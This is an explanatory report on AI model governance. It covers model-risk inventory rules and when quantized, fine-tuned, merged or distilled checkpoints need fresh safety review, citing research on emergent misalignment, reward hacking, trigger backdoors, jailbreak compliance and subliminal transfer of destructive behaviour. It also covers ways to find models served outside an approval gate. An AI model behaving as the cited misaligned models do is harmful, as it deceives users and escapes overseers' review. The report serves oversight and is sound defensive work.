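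Under the guidance, validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model, or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the validation work if an independent party reviews it critically. Internal auditors should then assess whether the inventory is accurate and complete. The pseudocode above has no equivalent of this last step, because it can only check models that somebody submits.

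On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance. They also withdrew the OCC's booklet on model risk for bank examiners, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text, is much looser about inventories. It describes them as "common industry practice" and replaces the list of suggested contents with "sufficient information to understand model risks". Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

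A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that it may use the model first if it has an urgent business need. It would then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these models. For now, a US bank that uses a large language model has to decide for itself whether to list it.

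### The UK's rules and what supervisors have found

The UK has kept firmer expectations in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These firms should keep "complete and accurate" information on models in use, under development or decommissioned. Each model's owner is accountable for recording it in the inventory and keeping the entry up to date. SS1/23's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative output, so it could include a language model that writes text.

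Each entry should also compare the model's intended use with its actual use. SageMaker's approval status does not include this comparison, which would help reveal whether staff had approved a model like R for internal use and then quietly connected it to a public website.

There is some evidence that firms do not always keep these inventories accurate. In October 2025 the regulator met 21 firms to discuss AI, and its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe inventories that contradicted the firms' own policies. For example, a firm's policy might set medium complexity as the minimum rating for any AI model, while its inventory rated such models as low. The regulator warned that inaccurate or missing information gives firms an incomplete view of their total risk. At a roundtable held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) that month, participants from ten banks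 and building societies said that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in inventory management. In January 2026 the regulator told international banks with known shortcomings under SS1/23 to make fixing them a priority (*International Banks Supervision*, 2026).

These sources do not include a count of missing models, and a wrong rating is a milder problem than a missing entry. ECB Banking Supervision has figures for the euro area, but they cover models it already knew about. Its investigations of banks' internal models between 2021 and 2023 produced an average of 17 findings each, a third of them of higher severity. The largest shares concerned model descriptions, processes and validation. These findings show that documentation can be poor even when a model is on the list.

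Departments that have only recently started building models may be more likely to leave them unlisted. An article on JD Supra, a legal and compliance news site, describes research that found the largest banks had the most developed practices. Functions newer to modelling, such as operational risk and human resources, probably had more models outside the central inventory and did more of their model management by hand.

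The Federal Reserve has statistical models that help its staff judge the condition of the banks they supervise. In December 2022, its inspector general reported that many of these models were in use without having gone through the Federal Reserve's own review and validation, partly because the committee in charge of reviews lacked resources. Among other improvements, the Federal Reserve OIG (2022) recommended a comprehensive model inventory that followed SR 11-7, the guidance the Federal Reserve had given to banks eleven years earlier.

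## When a derived checkpoint needs its own review

The 2011 US bank guidance left banks to judge which variations of a model needed their own validation. An AI developer that has approved R for internal use has to make a similar judgement about R's quantized (Q), further-trained (R2) and merged (M) descendants.

Suppose the developer makes three more checkpoints using the other common kinds of derivation. C is R in another file format. L is R with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an engineer trained for one team's work. D is a smaller model distilled from R. Reviewing all six checkpoints would be safe but expensive, and some of them probably behave almost exactly like R.

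### Format conversion and quantization

Converting R to a format with the same precision leaves its weights unchanged, so C has a new hash but should behave like R. In a small check of this, reported in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran the 16-bit weights of two chat models in two programs that use different file formats. The models' rates of complying with harmful requests differed between the programs by 2.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and neither difference was statistically significant. An engineer can still get a conversion wrong, for instance by leaving out the template that separates the user's words from the model's.

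Quantization can change a model's safety test results. Kaya's main experiment compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time, and its copy did so 24.2% of the time. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

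Kaya also tested whether any error of the same size would have these effects. Six versions with shuffled or random errors as large as the rounding error shifted each model in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero, so the pattern of the rounding matters. Adding only half of the rounding error to Llama's original weights made it 5.8 points less compliant, although it predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as before. An engineer who checks only that Q predicts text as well as R could miss a change like this. The number of bits is not a reliable guide either, because a 4-bit format from the llama.cpp project shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on.

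Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of these combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of the eleven, text quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

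The two studies seem to conflict on the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's copy refused about 23 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. The studies used different prompts, and Kaya argues that audits of the same model can give different results because each build has its own rounding error. Neither study tested a model close to R's size.

Quantization might also undo training that a review relied on. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of sensitive information that earlier training had removed. If the developer approved R because it had unlearned dangerous knowledge, reviewers would need to test Q for that knowledge.

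### Adapters and further training

Most adapters use a method called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *UV*

Here *r* is the rank, which is the number of columns in *U* and rows in *V*, and *α* controls the size of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 32 needs 1.6% as many numbers as *W*.

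L can therefore consist of R's original files and one small adapter file. A gate that hashes only R's files would allow the server to start even if it also loads an adapter that nobody has tested, so the approval has to name both R's files and the adapter. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that existing tools do not track which adapter depends on which base model, so an engineer could attach L's adapter to R2 and get no warning.

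A small adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger effect, first reported in 2025, which the researchers named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In one answer, it recommended a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

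Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the training data implies. If so, a reviewer could not predict the result from a lineage record that lists the dataset only as "insecure code".

The 20% figure probably overstates how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original team picked its eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using LoRA and two random seeds. Only two became misaligned under both seeds, but these were the large models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and R is presumably large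 too.

The effect also appeared late in training. In one 40-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment score then fell sharply. The researchers conclude that stopping early usually avoids the problem. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. Either way, a good result at step 8 would be poor evidence about the checkpoint at step 40.

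R2 could develop emergent misalignment even though no sensible developer would train it on disguised insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the known causes. Reward hacking is when a model in reinforcement learning earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and it could well happen during R2's extra weeks of training. R2 should also be more capable than R, since that was the purpose of the training, so tests showing that R lacked some dangerous ability may not apply to R2.

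Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent, using 3,202 test items that cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They used it on eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviours had become worse. A reviewer comparing R2 with R would therefore need a score for each behaviour. A refusal test would not be enough, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests.

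### Merging and distillation

M may not behave like something between R2 and F. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model with equal weighting, using four standard methods. Before merging, one version sorted medical prompts into four levels of harm with 77.0% accuracy, and the other refused 88.0% of jailbreaks. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but none sorted more than 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

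This probably happened because training for refusal had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as training for sorting, and so dominated the merge. The result comes from a single pair of one-billion-parameter models, but it shows that good test results for R2 and F separately would not establish that M is safe.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models and found that the effect on safety of adding a harmless skill, such as mathematics, depended on the base model. Merged models that looked equally safe on a fixed list of harmful prompts could differ greatly in how well they resisted an attacker who tried many approaches. M may have another weakness, because F came straight from B and has had none of R's reinforcement learning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging instruction-tuned models back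 towards their base models worsened their scores on a test of toxic text, while their hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. Mixing in F could weaken R2's safety training in a similar way.

D has its own starting weights and has only learned from R's outputs, so R's approval applies to it even less directly. Distillation can also weaken the student's own safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students complied with harmful requests more often after distillation on harmless tasks.

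The student may also pick up traits of the teacher that are not visible in the training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on the sanitized outputs of an unsafe teacher. These students became more likely to take destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, though they mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions.

It is uncertain how often a student model picks up traits from its teacher's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students only on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal. In one case, the student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter. *Selective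 Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained to match the teachers' output probabilities could inherit much more.

A thorough review of a checkpoint makes it less likely that a checkpoint derived from it has inherited a problem, but provides little evidence about what the derived checkpoint lost during its own training.

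### Three rules for inheriting an approval

The simplest rule is that every new content hash needs a review. The six derived checkpoints would then need six reviews, including one for C, where reviewers would almost certainly find nothing. At a week each, the reviews would occupy a team for six weeks. The rule catches every change to the weights, provided that it counts adapter files, but misses changes to the rest of the system. For example, one approval would cover both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because they differ only in their safeguards.

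A second option is to list low-risk operations and let C inherit R's approval if every job on the path from R to C is on the list. The developer would need five reviews if the list included only same-precision conversion. Adding 8-bit quantization would reduce this to four if Q is an 8-bit copy. Reasonable evidence supports that addition. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. In Kadadekar's study, AI-judged refusal rates moved by less than 3 points in all 16 copies that used the 5-, 6- and 8-bit formats.

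Each entry on the list should specify the method, the number of bits and the software version. If an entry said only "quantization", all ten copies that Kadadekar classes as dangerous or nearly so would inherit their originals' approval. The rule also depends heavily on accurate lineage. If an engineer converts R2 but the record lists R as the input, the converted file inherits an approval that R2 never had.

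A third rule would require a short set of tests on each derived checkpoint, and a full review if its capabilities or behaviour have changed by more than some threshold. R2, M and D would probably exceed the threshold, C would not, and Q and L might. The developer would face six rounds of short tests and three to five full reviews.

The threshold has to allow for noise. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same, so a rule that reacts to single changed answers would flag nearly everything. If two checkpoints answer the same *n* prompts and a share *c* of the verdicts differ, the 95% margin of error on the change in the rate is roughly

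1.96 × √(*c*/*n*).

For Kaya's 4-bit copies, *c* was as high as 0.18. At that value, the margin is about 4 points with 400 prompts and 8 points with 100, so a 5-point threshold would need the larger set.

Developers should compare a derived checkpoint with R, the last checkpoint that people reviewed, and not simply with its immediate parent. Otherwise, four successive changes could each lower refusal by 4 points without reaching the threshold, and the final checkpoint would be 16 points worse than the one the developer approved. Developers can find the nearest reviewed ancestor by tracing the lineage graph backward.

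Kadadekar tried a quick screening test that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged 22 of 45 quantized copies for direct safety testing, including all ten that were dangerous or nearly dangerous. Testing only the flagged copies would save about half the work, but Kadadekar tuned the screening test on the same 45 copies and says it needs recalibration before use elsewhere.

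Any such rule misses behaviour that the short tests do not cover. A model with emergent misalignment would probably pass a test of refusals alone. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, which an ordinary test set is unlikely to include.

| Rule | Full reviews for C, Q, L, R2, M and D | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every new hash | 6 | Changed safeguards around the same weights |
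| Listed operations | 4 or 5 | Faulty conversions and wrong lineage records |
| Measured change | Probably 3 to 5, plus 6 rounds of short tests | Behaviour outside the tests, including triggers |

A mixture of the three seems better than any one of them. C could inherit R's approval after a quick check that their outputs match. Q could have the short tests against R, with a full review if they find a change. L, R2, M and D should have full reviews. L should have one even though it may look like a minor change, because every misaligned open model in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment was a LoRA fine-tune. This would mean four full reviews, or five if the short tests find a change in Q.

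### Where the law draws the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run, even if its provider later distils, quantizes or merges it. B and the checkpoints the developer made from it would therefore count as one model. However, one review would not be enough, because providers of the most advanced models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk, must assess risks throughout the model's life, including before key decisions.

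The position is different if another company modifies R. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether

training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

If the company cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. A company that exceeds it mainly has to document its own changes, but for a model with systemic risk it must also assess and reduce that risk.

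This test determines who has legal duties, but it would be a poor trigger for safety reviews. Schreiber and Goldstein produced emergent misalignment with 5,400 training examples, or 2.7 million tokens assuming 500 tokens per example. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a company modifying a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 3 trillion to cross the threshold, over a million times as many. Ordinary quantization takes hardly any compute. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and says its approach may change.

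The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is closer to the rule based on measured change. It allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed reference model for a particular risk if three conditions are met. The ways the risk could arise must not be materially different, the new model's scores on light benchmarks must be at most slightly higher, and no known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk. The developer may then skip independent external evaluation for that risk.

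Q would probably pass the benchmark condition, since quantization rarely makes a model more capable. Only the condition about known differences would cover weaker refusals, and a developer that had not tested Q's refusals might not know they had weakened.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but the largest developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A report is due only when a developer makes the model available to third parties, so replacing R with R2 as the staff's coding assistant would not require one.

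### When the tested version is not the released one

Even a strict rule fails if reviewers test a different checkpoint from the one people use. A mismatch of this kind affected a popularity ranking in April 2025, when Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where users vote between the answers of anonymous models. Meta had tuned an experimental version for conversation and entered that in the ranking, but released different weights to the public. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

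Some developers now state which version they tested. OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, identifies the checkpoint used for each set of results. Outside testers and the team checking for dangerous capabilities tested a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the release version. OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied, in effect extending the earlier approval to a model that had received a small amount of further training.

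Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 avoids most of this problem by focusing on final snapshots. But if a team resumes training for another day, it will have a new final snapshot. A content hash in the evaluation report identifies exactly which snapshot was evaluated.

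## Using gaps in lineage to find unreviewed models

An approval gate checks only the models that people submit to it. To find the others, a developer can list the models in use, look each one up in the developer's records, and investigate any that can't be connected to an approval. Content hashes automate much of this work. The records of some models will still have gaps, and the developer has to judge how suspicious each gap is.

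### Collecting the four lists

The imaginary developer starts by listing the checkpoints in storage. A program searches the artifact store and any other disks it can reach, computes a content hash for each checkpoint, and records the checkpoint's path, size, date and owner. This is slow but feasible. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes, so a machine that reads 2 gigabytes per second would need about 17 minutes to hash it.

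The models that serving and evaluation systems have loaded come next. The loading software can log the hash of every file it reads, including adapters, along with the time, the intended use and the person who started the load. Servers set up by hand may not use that software, so the developer also has to scan its machines.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, used such scans to look for unapproved AI agents on a Windows workstation. Their test bench had 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two rules that considered only the structure of processes and network connections flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent. Their own detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged none of these programs, but it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. A search for model servers would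 probably have the same two problems. Training jobs and servers both fill GPU memory, so the scan has to identify the weights as well. A server that runs for 20 minutes at a random time has only a one-in-three chance of being up during an hourly scan.

The list of job outputs comes from the metadata store and from the scheduler, the program that assigns GPUs to jobs. The list should include merges, quantizations and conversions, some of which run on CPUs, so the scheduler doesn't log them.

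Compute accounting is one way to test whether the list of jobs is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes it for checking that a party to a treaty has declared its large training runs. The inspector adds up the computing used by all the declared jobs and compares the sum with the cluster's total capacity over the same period. Suppose a cluster of 1,024 GPUs runs for 30 days, or 737,280 GPU-hours, and the recorded jobs account for 700,000. The unexplained 5% is probably idle time and crashed jobs, but more than 400 fine-tuning runs of 80 GPU-hours each would also fit into it. The check could therefore rule out a secret pretraining run on that cluster, but not a secret fine-tune.

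It is better to count GPU-hours than arithmetic operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An honest operator might report a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The registry entries and their approvals are the easiest to collect, because the developer can simply export them.

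### Matching and sorting

For each model in gated use (any use that requires approval), the developer compares content hashes first. If no hash matches, it looks for the job that wrote the files and for that job's parent checkpoint. In pseudocode:

```
sort(m, use):
    if an approval for this use has m's content hash:     APPROVED
    j = the job that wrote m's files, if the records have one
    if j derived m from an approved checkpoint
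       and the rules let that approval pass to m:         APPROVED
    if the registry has an entry for m's hash
       or for the output of j:                            NOT APPROVED
    otherwise:                                            UNMATCHED
```

R's hash matches the one in its approval. The hash of C, the converted copy, does not, but the conversion job links C to R, so it may inherit R's approval. R2 is registered with the status PendingManualApproval, so if it is answering requests, it is classed as not approved. The model called "assistant-new" on the internal server is classed as unmatched because it has no matching hash and no recorded job.

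If a model is registered but not approved, the developer can stop it or ask the owner named in its entry whether an approval exists somewhere else, such as in an e-mail. The developer has to decide what a gap means only for unmatched models, and may be able to identify some of those by comparing their weights with those of known checkpoints.

JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* describes a commercial tool with similar labels. The tool classifies the models it detects as managed, partially managed or unmanaged, and counts the artifacts in which it found each one. An administrator can bring an unmanaged model under governance by allowing it. This changes the model's status in the catalogue, but somebody still has to test the model.

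Matching by job is less certain than matching by hash. Meta (2025) describes how its engineers trace personal data through the company's systems. Some logs record only that a dataset was read or only that one was written, so the engineers join the two using job identifiers and other details of where the code ran. For AI models, they extract links from the configuration files of training jobs and also record links while the jobs run. In web systems, they treat a link as high-confidence if the same data went in and came out, and pass weaker candidates to human reviewers. A developer could sort possible matches for its unmatched models in the same way.

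### Types of lineage gap

Four kinds of gap are likely to turn up, and each can have innocent or worrying causes.

| Gap | Innocent causes | Worrying causes |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint with no producing job | Someone downloaded it from outside; the script crashed after saving it; it is older than the tracking system | Someone trained or merged it on a machine outside the pipeline |
| A training job with no parent checkpoint | The job started from random weights, as B's did; the code contained the parent's path, so the platform missed it | Someone started from a checkpoint that reviewers had rejected |
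| A job with no registered output | The run failed, or produced a model that nobody wanted | Someone copied the output and uses it elsewhere |
| A served model with no registry entry | It is a renamed or converted copy of an approved model | Someone started a server to avoid the gate |

A training job with no registered output is almost useless as evidence by itself, because developers never use most of the models they train. A served model with no registry entry deserves more attention because people are already using it.

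Two weak clues can also support each other. Suppose the files of "assistant-new" total 400 gigabytes, and a job with no registered output wrote 400 gigabytes on the evening before the server started. That job probably made the model, so the developer knows to ask whoever ran it.

Gaps in lineage often have mixed causes too. An engineer in a hurry may serve a fine-tuned model from a spare machine because the approved route is slow, without meaning to hide anything. The model is still unreviewed, and the engineer's motives matter only after the search has found it.

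### How often a gap is a correct warning

Suppose the developer flags every model in gated use that has any lineage gap. Assume it has 10,000 models in gated use, of which 200 are unreviewed, and that 80% of the unreviewed models and 30% of the reviewed ones have gaps.

| | Gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Reviewed | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,100 | 6,900 | 10,000 |

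Of the 3,100 flags, 160 (about 5%) correctly identify unreviewed models. The share is low even though gaps are much more common among unreviewed models, because there are 49 times as many reviewed ones. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the staff will spend 1,550 hours, or nearly ten for every unreviewed model they find. Picking models at random would be less effective, since only 2% are unreviewed.

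The search also misses 40 unreviewed models whose lineage looks complete. Some may be like R2, with a full history and a pending approval. A simple lookup of approvals would catch these. Others may have a false history, for instance because someone overwrote an approved checkpoint's files and the records contain no hash.

If better logging cuts the share of reviewed models with gaps from 30% to 1%, the developer gets 98 false alarms instead of 2,940. About 62% of the 258 flags are then correct, and investigating them all takes 129 hours. The developer still misses the same 40 unreviewed models.

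In general, let *π* be the share of models that are unreviewed, *s* the share of unreviewed models with a gap, and *f* the share of reviewed models with a gap. Then

P(unreviewed | gap) = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The same formula is easier to use with odds:

odds after seeing a gap = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *s*/*f*.

In the example, the starting odds that a model is unreviewed are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. With *s* at 80%, a gap multiplies these odds by 2.7 when *f* is 30% and by 80 when *f* is 1%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if *s*/*f* exceeds 49, so the developer needs *f* below about 1.6%. Raising *s* helps much less. If every unreviewed model had a gap and *f* stayed at 30%, only 6.4% of flags would be right.

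The share of flags that are right also depends on how often people skip reviews. With the original leaky records, but with half of all models unreviewed, 73% of flags would be right. A gap is therefore stronger evidence of a skipped review at a company that hardly enforces its review rules than at one that mostly does.

A developer can reduce *f* by improving its logging or by sorting models before flagging them. A reviewed model might have an approval with the right content hash and lack only the origin of one dataset. This is a lineage gap, but it is no reason to suspect that nobody reviewed the model. If the developer flags only models it can't match to an approval, *f* becomes the share of reviewed models that it can't match, which should be a good deal smaller than 30%.

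To measure *f*, the developer could use meeting minutes or e-mails, rather than the registry, to identify a sample of models that reviewers approved, and then count how many are unmatched. Measuring *s* is harder because the developer only knows about the unreviewed models it has already found. Security staff could start some unapproved test models by various routes and count how many the search flags, though engineers may use routes that the testers didn't think of.

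### Estimating how many models are on neither list

A model that is on none of the lists can't produce a flag. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in an area without counting them all. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. The Lincoln–Petersen method uses these numbers to estimate the whole population.

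Suppose the developer's registry lists 9,000 models in gated use. Inspectors then examine a random selection of machines and find 1,200 models in gated use, of which 1,080 are in the registry. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of models on both, the estimated total is

*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 9,000 × 1,200 / 1,080 = 10,000.

Of the 1,200 models the inspectors found, 1,080 (90%) were in the registry. The registry's 9,000 models are therefore probably about 90% of all models in gated use, which puts the total at about 10,000. Chance variation in what the inspectors find would usually change this estimate by less than 200. The two lists together contain 9,000 + 1,200 − 1,080 = 9,120 different models, which leaves about 880 on neither. These 880 have no record, but some may have had a review that nobody logged.

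The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a model's chance of being on the other. The US Census Bureau makes a similar assumption when it checks its population count. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the bureau compares the census with a separate survey to estimate how many people the census missed. But someone who avoids the census because they distrust the government will probably avoid the survey too. The National Academies call the resulting error "correlation bias", which arises when the two counts are not independent or when some people are harder to count than others.

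An engineer who deliberately leaves a model out of the registry is likely to run it on a machine that inspectors can't easily reach. If there were 2,000 models that could never appear on either list, besides the 10,000 above, the three counts would not change. The developer would still estimate 10,000 models, 880 of them unrecorded, when the true numbers were 12,000 and 2,880.

Models need not be completely hidden for this to happen. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be a model's chances of being on each list, with averages *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ across all *N* models. If the two lists are independent for any given model, then roughly

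*N̂* ≈ *N* / (1 + cov(*p*₁, *p*₂)/(*p̄*₁*p̄*₂)).

When models that are hard to find in one way also tend to be hard to find in the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the fraction in the denominator is 0.2, so the estimate is 12,000/1.2 = 10,000.

Failed matches cause the opposite error. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, studied this with lists of people with diabetes, where a typing mistake can hide that two entries are for the same patient. They adapted methods that ecologists use for animals that lose their tags, which is in effect what happens to a checkpoint when it is renamed or converted. If the developer failed to recognise a tenth of the 1,080 matches, it would count 972, estimate a total of 11,111, and conclude that about 1,880 models, instead of 880, were on neither list.

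The estimate is best treated as a minimum, and only when the matching is good. If the matching is poor, the developer should fix it before worrying about hidden models. Choosing lists that depend on different people and systems also helps, because two lists from the same pipeline will miss the same models and overlap almost completely.

### What organisations have found by comparing lists

No frontier AI company appears to have published the results of a reconciliation like this one. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from a company called Acme Financial Services. The paper's program found four active models in the company's Amazon cloud account and compared them with the company's registry. One, a fine-tuned classifier in production called acme-custom-classifier-v1, was missing from the registry and had no recorded training history, risk rating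 or owner. The names make this look like a demonstration, and even if it is real, four models are too few to estimate how often models go unregistered.

*CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes Meta's lineage graphs as having billions of nodes. Meta needed several years to list and label its data assets. It first asked each team to send in lineage records, but progress was slow, so its engineers put the recording code into shared software libraries. Meta measures how much of its activity the records cover, but its account gives no figure. Meta collects the records for privacy purposes, so even a coverage figure would not show how many models had skipped a review.

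Better numbers are available for other kinds of asset. The Jacksonville Office of Inspector General's *IT Asset Inventory Control Audit* (2025) compared the Florida city's inventory of in-use laptops and desktops against the records in Microsoft Intune, its device management software. Only 681 devices were in both, while 507 were only in the inventory and 3,973 were only in Intune.

There is little reason to believe the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from these counts, which would be about 8,100 devices, nearly 3,000 of them on neither list. City departments sometimes buy computers outside the usual purchasing process, and these can legitimately be in Intune but not in the inventory. Other computers never connect to the city's user accounts, so they would not be in Intune. An AI developer would get a similarly unreliable estimate if it compared its registry with every checkpoint that anyone had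 loaded, including those in tests that need no approval.

The auditors got a more useful result from purchase orders. Of the 767 computers the city had ordered, 24 (3.1%) had no inventory record. All of the computers belonged in the inventory, so each missing record was a real gap. The auditors also wanted to check how quickly staff recorded new devices, but many of the acquisition dates in the inventory were earlier than the orders. A developer that matches jobs to models by time could have similar trouble.

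GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, examined the inventory of AI uses at the IRS, the federal tax agency. In June 2025 the inventory had 126 active entries, 62 of which had at least one problem, such as a missing status. The IRS began 43 of its AI projects before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to list and on the time it took to tell staff. A search for gaps in 2022 would have flagged these projects, even though the cause was often only an administrative delay of this kind.

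GAO also found AI tools that were missing from the inventory, including several that the agency's criminal investigators used. The responsible officials knew about the AI governance process but did not realise that it applied to tools from contractors. A missing entry was a good clue that a tool had not been reviewed, because the same misunderstanding could keep it out of both the inventory and the oversight process. The auditors could not find these tools from the inventory alone, so they read documents and interviewed staff.

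Open-source software offers the closest parallel to tracing a model back to a review. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, selected 33,895 updates to popular software packages and tried to trace each published file to its source code, and each change in that code to a review. They could not analyse 26.4% of them, mostly because nobody had labelled which version of the source code the update came from. Of the 24,944 they could analyse, 20.1% contained at least one file that was not in the source repository. Many of these files were legitimate, such as code that a compiler had generated from the source.

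Among package updates with traceable changes, reviewers had checked every change in only 11.0% and none in 36.5%. Small groups of volunteers maintain many of these packages, so the figures are weak evidence of review rates at AI companies. But they do show that a complete history doesn't guarantee review, which is why the three-way sort checks for the approval itself.

Imtiaz and Williams did not measure whether people reviewed untraceable changes less often than traceable ones, which a developer would need to know to estimate *s*/*f*. They suspected the reverse for some JavaScript packages, because packages whose published files come from a compiler leave more untraceable files but may also have more careful maintainers. They noticed that packages from Babel and Facebook were compiled this way and had reviews for most of their changes. If that pattern is general, flagging packages with untraceable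 files would draw attention to some of the best-reviewed code. Similarly, a large AI team with a complicated, well-supervised pipeline might have more gaps than one engineer with a single script.

### Which flags to check first

With 3,100 flags and time to investigate 300, the developer should start with the models that could do the most harm if nobody had reviewed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information that companies should disclose under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The same headings would work for ranking flags.

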